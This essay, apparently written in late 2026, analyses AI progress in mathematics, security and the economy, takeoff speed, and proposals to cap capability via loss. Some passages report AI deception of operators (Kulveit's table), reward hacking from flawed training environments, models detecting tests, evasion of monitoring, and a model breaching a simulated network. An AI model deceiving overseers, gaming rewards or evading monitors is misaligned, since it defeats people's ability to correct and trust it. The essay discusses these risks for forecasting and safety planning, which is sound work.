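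Then AI began to solve problems that nobody had solved before. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* starts its timeline in May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September another OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859.

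Counting the open math problems AI has solved misses nearly all of its earlier progress. An open problem is one that nobody has solved, so the count stays at zero while AI improves from the level of a child to that of a professor. The count starts to rise when AI can do something the best mathematicians have not managed. Famous open problems all require ability beyond that point, and many may require similar levels of it. Steady improvement in AI could then leave the count flat for a long time before it rises steeply.

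AI also moved quickly through the range of professional ability. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers said that in 2026 AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a top researcher. This is some evidence that the range of human ability is narrow, at least in mathematics. Few people expected this. Understanding AI reports that skilled forecasters had given AI a 10% chance of solving another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

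### More ability or more effort?

Companies also began to try much harder. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for the Millennium problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. If such spending explained most of the 32 solutions, they would be weak evidence of how steeply results depend on the design of the AI.

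A release in October is a better test, because OpenAI spent little on each problem. It gave one unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (The Indian Express) reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service at the time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole exercise cost between $0.4 million and $4 million.

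OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems it tried. The results included 90 on problems from an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems. Mathematicians had spent far more than three hours on many of these, so effort can't be the main reason the model got results on them. The results also covered most areas of mathematics, as Yudkowsky would expect if many thresholds coincide.

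The timing of the results still depended partly on effort. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI widened its tests because its models had reached the top of its existing benchmarks. In late November, volunteers tried the same approach with AI tools that anyone could buy. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* says that their website listed 2,616 solved problems within days. Many were minor, and some of the proofs were for problems that people had mistranslated for the proof checker. But the rest show that public models already had an overhang of ability that went unused until someone set them to work.

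Researchers could separate ability from effort by giving successive models the same 4,000 problems and the same computing power. Nobody has published such a comparison, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not released data on the problems its model failed to solve. The number of problems solved could easily jump without any sudden gain in ability. Suppose the difficulty of the problems follows a normal distribution, and an earlier model could have solved 4 of them. Going from 4 to 234 would then take a gain in ability of about 1.5 standard deviations. A second gain of the same size would bring the total to about 1,900.

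The most likely explanation is that AI's ability passed a level at which many problems became feasible, and companies then paid to find out how many. The number of solved problems rises steeply with AI's ability, and the surge of effort concentrated the results in fewer months.

### What a solved problem changes

The October results have had very little effect outside mathematics so far. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, knew of no direct practical use for any of them. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that one is a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation common in engineering, but the gain is too small for anyone to adopt the method soon. Another speeds up matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the world's computing power, but according to a summary quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), nobody has yet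 found a case in which it is faster in practice.

Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them. That understanding will take time, because OpenAI published more than 700 papers at once and Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of computer code. *Slopocalypse*, a mathematics blog post, argues that solving problems earns credit only as a proxy for new understanding. If so, the rapid rise in solved problems leads into a much slower stage, where people have to read the proofs and learn from them. That stage could speed up if AI also did the understanding and found the applications, a possibility Aaronson raises but doesn't welcome.

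### Software security

In software security, AI has increased both the number of known flaws and the number that attackers exploit. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

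Even with a steady share, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, because 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The effect was therefore proportional to the number of recorded flaws. That could still change, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded this autumn. The count also leaves out any flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. But software makers can repair recorded flaws, so recording more of them could eventually make software safer.

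### Why the economy has hardly moved

The effect of AI on total output is much smaller. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Companies spend most of the money on imports, which add nothing to American output. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. These effects come from investing in AI and would occur even if nobody found the finished data centers useful. The benefits of using AI should appear as higher productivity, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large".

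One reason is that AI speeds up only part of most work. If it makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Total speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |

In the top row, making AI a hundred times faster barely changes the total speed-up, because people still do half the work at the old speed. In the last column, raising AI's share of the work from 90% to 99% increases the total speed-up from about 10 to 91. Bottlenecks therefore limit AI's effects while they last, but removing the final ones could have a large effect quickly.

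*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates such bottlenecks with an agent that looks for improvements by choosing ideas and testing them. Greater intelligence helps the agent choose better but doesn't shorten the tests. An agent that always chose the best available idea finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. A highly intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one when tests were quick, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed official permission.

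Luuk assumed that intelligence can't shorten a test, so the simulation can't show whether a clever AI would find a way around slow tests. But it does help explain why mathematics changed before the rest of the economy, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for patients to recover, a factory to open or a regulator to decide.

Adoption takes time even when a product is ready. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player that anyone can copy. Most people already have a player that is nearly as good, so they switch gradually. Suppose that every year a tenth of the firms that don't yet use a new AI system start to use it. Then 10% of firms will use it after one year, 41% after five and 65% after ten. After a sudden improvement in AI, output would then grow faster but wouldn't jump.

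In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

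Slow adoption by organizations and AI's weak open-ended skills could each explain why output has barely changed, but they lead to different predictions. If AI can already do much of the work and firms are slow to use it, its effects should spread gradually. If most jobs require the same skills that AI lacks, such as judging what is worth doing, AI would reach the thresholds for those jobs at nearly the same time, and the economy could then change much faster. The 2026 data don't show which explanation matters more.

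### AI that works on AI

AI research has fewer outside bottlenecks than most work because the people who build the AI are also its first users. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

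If all research consisted of such tasks and the agents did their share instantly, research would have been 1.3 times as fast as without AI in March and 1.85 times as fast in October, by the formula above. Another doubling of the share, to 92%, would make it 12.5 times as fast. The real gains are smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, have to check the results, and wait for experiments that agents can't shorten without more computing power. But a steady rise in the share of automated work could still bring a steep rise in speed as the share approaches 100%.

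For feedback to turn this into lasting acceleration, each improvement in AI must speed up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find:

time for the next doubling of ability = time for the last doubling × (increase in research needed ÷ increase in research speed)

Suppose each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before, and the first takes a year. These are the months that each doubling would take:

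| Increase in research speed per doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| 1.4 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.75 times | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The middle row is a threshold, like the critical point of a nuclear pile. AI helps with the research in all three rows, but progress speeds up only in the bottom one. The doubling times in that row shrink so fast that their sum never exceeds 60 months, so ability would become infinite within that time if nothing else, such as the supply of chips, limited it. After the second doubling, however, the top and bottom rows are only about four months apart.

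Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to tell which row applies. METR's findings at Anthropic show that research has sped up, but they don't show how much harder it is becoming. AI Impacts points out that positive feedback is common but very rarely grows fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else.

Yudkowsky sees the Riemann proof as evidence that a feedback loop of AI improving AI is close. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Developers can test whether a new training method lowers a model's loss. It is harder to test whether a research direction is worth a year of work, and the methods behind the proof may help much less with that. Understanding AI suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems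 in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Four years or one

Christiano's forecast that world output will double in four years before it doubles in one requires growth to pass through an intermediate stage. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. If growth rises from 3% to 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96% in successive years, output more than doubles in the four years ending with 48% growth, before any one-year doubling begins, so the forecast is right. If growth instead goes from 3% to 12, 48 and 192%, output rises by only 76% in the four years before growth reaches 192%, and then nearly triples in one year, so the forecast is wrong even though growth rose every year.

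In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky predicts that world GDP will stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends the world. He thinks that the economy tends strongly to return to its usual path, and that regulation will hold back any AI too weak to bypass it.

The small effect on GDP so far fits Yudkowsky's forecast and the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, but it is also what Christiano would expect if the intermediate stage has not started. Results in mathematics also give some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expected weaker versions to come first, and they did, with systems that solved school exercises and later olympiad problems. Yudkowsky expected that weaker versions might have little impact before a sudden rise, and none of those systems had solved a famous open problem.

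Christiano also expected extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". Mathematicians may feel that this already describes their world, but it does not describe most of the economy. Christiano's forecast would fail if AI able to double world output in a year arrived in 2028 and growth stayed near 3% until then. It would come true in December 2030 if growth of 19% a year began today and lasted.

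World output may also do neither. If organizations adapt slowly and people keep control of AI, growth could rise to 5% or 6% and stay there, doubling output every 12 to 14 years. Neither side would then win this test, even if AI had solved many mathematical problems.

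## What follows for forecasting AGI and preparing for it?

AI developers test each model before they release it or build the next one, so their plans depend on how well one model's results predict the next model's. Suppose a test scores a dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and a company's safeguards work up to a score of 60. If each model scores about 5 points higher than the last, a company whose current model scores 45 can expect its safeguards to work for three more models. But if the score jumps from 30 to 70 in one step, the company gets no warning from the test at 30.

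The most that a new model can surprise its developers is

largest surprise = steepest slope × size of the step between tests

If the score can rise by at most 20 points each time computing power triples, and developers test after every tripling, no model can beat the last by more than 20 points. Testing twice as often, after every 1.7-fold increase, cuts the largest possible gain between tests to 10 points. Mathematicians call a function with a limit on its slope *Lipschitz continuous*. Ordinary continuity sets no such limit, so a planner who knows only that progress is continuous can't work out how often to test. If progress is discontinuous, testing more often doesn't make the jump at the discontinuity any smaller.

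### Google DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on the assumption of *approximate continuity*, which is that AI's general capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities can grow in calendar time. If AI automates research, the inputs themselves could grow so fast that people would have very little time to notice problems and react.

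They admit that developers following the plan would very likely miss some major problem if AI went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. They don't expect such a jump, because AI progress has not looked that discontinuous. This assumption is reasonable for general ability. Broad indices of AI ability have since changed pace more than they have jumped, and large jumps were rare in earlier technologies.

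DeepMind relies on the assumption that AI capabilities will improve without large jumps. This lets the company test safety methods on each generation of models and correct the flaws that appear as models improve. It also lets the company prepare only for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave much more powerful AI for later.

But many dangers come from particular abilities, which can rise much more steeply than the average. To prevent misuse, such as a hacker using AI to attack a power grid, DeepMind defines a level of ability at which serious harm becomes possible and ties it to a test score. The company then uses forecasts of when models will reach that score to decide when its safeguards must be ready. A steep rise is manageable if the forecast is right, but one ability is harder to forecast than an average, as Britain's AI Security Institute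 found when GPT-6 Astra broke into the institute's simulated company network.

Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that people with very different expectations about AI can all accept promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". Such promises work only if the tests are accurate, and good tests are becoming scarce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk can't exceed some level. They can support that argument only with tests that the model fails. Once a model passes every test, its developers can't tell from the results how much more it can do.

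### Kulveit's systems in between

Kulveit thinks that assumptions about continuity lie behind many disagreements over AI safety, including some that seem to be about other things. People who expect a jump tend to sort AI systems into two kinds, while he expects a third kind in between:

| Before the jump | In between | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that work only in familiar fields | Systems that reason across fields, within limits | Systems whose abilities extend to almost any field |
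| Systems too weak to be lethal or to help much with safety | Systems somewhat better than people in a few fields, but bad at planning a takeover | Systems strong enough to help with safety, and to kill everyone |
| Systems too inept to deceive their operators | Systems that try to deceive and get caught | Systems that deceive without anyone noticing |

If the middle column stays empty, lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and people have to make the first strong system safe on the first try. Researchers who expect this often look for one decisive act that would end the danger. If the middle column fills up, researchers get several tries and can use systems they trust to help make slightly stronger ones safe. Kulveit suggests testing for deception throughout training, so that developers notice it increasing in time to stop.

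He doubts that evidence will settle the matter soon, because people's sense of it comes from a lifetime of mathematics and science, and clever people can fit most new facts, including the recent results in mathematics, to either view.

Kulveit doesn't think continuity makes AI safe. People could get every system to behave as its developers intended and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood. Gradual change would also make today's politics a worse guide, because the world would become strange well before the most powerful systems arrived.

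### Smooth progress can outrun safeguards

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the difference between what AI can do and what people can control the *capability-control gap*. It widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even without a jump. Suppose safeguards can handle twice the capability of today's AI. If capability doubles every four months and safeguards double every six, AI catches up with them after a year. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the gap helps in thinking about the problem but can't yet predict when AI will outgrow its safeguards. Safeguards may also remain more than adequate for a while as the gap widens.

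According to the Free Press Journal, Pachocki thinks AI will help with safety research, but probably not enough for it to keep pace with how much AI could speed up training.

One response is to start building AGI early and proceed slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for this in more detail than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had. If developers wait, computing power and unused ideas accumulate, and this overhang could make later progress more abrupt. Extra time is also more useful once powerful systems exist, because researchers can experiment on them and lawmakers can see what they are regulating.

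Commenters on the essay objected that a company can't simply choose a slow takeoff, since the speed depends mostly on the technology. One of them guessed that developers who press ahead give up six months now for three extra months later. That trade makes sense if a month late in takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought a late month was worth ten current ones for safety research, but said even a "slow" takeoff might be too fast for society to adapt to. The trade doesn't help if the companies spend the later months racing each other.

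### Limits set on a proxy

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

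The most important detail is how to measure the distance between AI and people. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Eight days earlier, in OpenAI's essay on perplexity, Pachocki had proposed common limits based on it.

Perplexity (or its logarithm, loss) is useful because it changes smoothly, is fairly easy to forecast, and reflects better methods as well as more chips. A limit on computing power alone misses better methods. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the number above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies.

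Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists his figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index:

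| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while the score rose by 22 points. If the scale matches Epoch's, that gain equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. A limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

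Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A safety limit needs the upper bound, because its purpose is to guarantee that models on the permitted side can't do too much. The difficulty applies to any proxy:

ability = f(proxy, everything else)

Keeping the proxy fixed limits ability only if the other factors that affect ability also stay fixed, or can add no more than a known amount. For loss, these factors include reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools, and developers are improving all of them.

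A limit on loss would itself give developers a reason to change how loss relates to capability. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. For example, a developer facing a limit on OpenAI's measure, which uses code, could leave similar code out of pretraining and teach programming later through reinforcement learning.

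Developers could also comply honestly with a cap on pretraining and still make AI more dangerous. They would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can train a model to earn rewards in ways nobody intended. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's larger pretrained models have scored better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan warns that these scores are hard to interpret because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

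Pachocki had acknowledged several of these weaknesses. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes his list, which also notes that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Where to set a limit depends heavily on this floor. Suppose a limit allows loss to fall from 0.70 to 0.65. If the floor is 0.60, that halves the avoidable part of the loss, which took about a hundred times more computing power in DeepMind's 2022 experiments. If the floor is 0.40, the same scaling relationship implies that the drop takes only about 3.4 times more computing power.

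Comparing companies is easier. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, split into tokens the same way, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz notes that this makes the two directly comparable, but it doesn't show which abilities go with that loss. Pachocki thinks research on deep learning could change as suddenly as mathematics did. If so, a limit meant to stop short of that change would have to be set at a level nobody knows yet.

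Kaplan would combine loss with three other measures: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. His measures are closer to the harms people worry about. However, developers can measure a finished model only once they have it, and if the steep stretch is shorter than the step from one model to the next, they will already have crossed it. Developers can use loss beforehand as a sign that a large step is coming, but not to predict how large the effects will be.

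A limit can also make the next step larger. Suppose the computing power available for training grows tenfold a year, including the gains from better methods. If a limit holds for two years and then disappears, the next model could use a hundred times as much as the last. Raising the limit gradually would prevent this. Short delays matter much less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. At the assumed rate, available computing power would grow by about 30% in six weeks.

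### A procedure for forecasters

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to prepare for several possible futures and to choose in advance which events will make them reconsider. One example is AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own. A forecaster could estimate when that will happen as follows.

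**It helps to name the input and the outcome.** The outcome here is success on a project that would take a skilled person three working weeks, or 120 hours. The input is METR's time horizon, which stood at up to 27 hours in November 2026. Forecasting in stages lets people see later which stage went wrong. For example, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then its test scores from that rating.

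If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, or falls back to the older pace of seven months, METR's formula (with k equal to 1) gives these dates:

| Success on three-week projects | Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 hours | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 80% | 480 hours | February 2028 | April 2029 |

These dates apply to projects like METR's, which have clear instructions and checkable results. Naam's comparison suggests that work inside AI companies is more than 30 times harder to automate. At the faster pace, that would delay 80% success until the second half of 2029, or later if the gap is growing, as he argues.

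Researchers can sort a model's failures by cause to see whether fixing one weakness would greatly raise its success rate. Suppose a model fails 80% of long projects. If eight unrelated weaknesses cause equal shares of the failures, fixing one raises success from 20% to 30%. If a single weakness causes four fifths of the failures, fixing it raises success to 84%. METR found in November that models couldn't design useful tests of AI. If long projects mostly fail because models are bad at deciding what to check, success could stay below the forecast for a while and then quickly exceed it, and average scores alone wouldn't reveal this in advance.

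**Compare the steps with the steep stretch.** Suppose a new leading model appears every two months and the steep stretch runs from 20% to 80% success. Its length depends on k, which measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer:

| k | Growth in horizon across the stretch | Time it takes | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times | 14 months | about 7 |
| 2 | 4 times | 7 months | between 3 and 4 |
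| 4 | 2 times | under 4 months | fewer than 2 |

If k is 1, several models would do these projects badly before one did them well, whereas if k is 4, success could go from rare to normal with a single release.

The measurements also have to be precise enough to show the steps. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model can't do to set an upper limit on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the range of estimates for its time horizon spanned about 13 months of progress at the current pace, nearly the whole period in the top row. METR will need harder tasks to measure three-week projects well.

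**State what would change the forecast.** For this one, a forecaster could write down in December 2026:

- If the horizon doubles within two months twice in a row on the same tasks, the dates are too late.
- If it takes more than seven months to double, they are too early.
- If one improvement removes most failures on long tasks, the trend is no longer a good guide, and forecasters should test the new model before they estimate anything.
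- If METR's scores rise while success on real projects stalls, the benchmark has stopped tracking the outcome.

The measure behind each trigger has to be just as definite. Sarma and colleagues also suggest reconsidering plans when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's figure of 46% in October covers only two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers chose to hand over, though it looks close to that threshold. People who agree on the trigger could therefore still disagree about whether AI had reached it.

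Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold between yearly assessments. With k at 1, this raises the success rate on three-week projects from 20% to over 70%.
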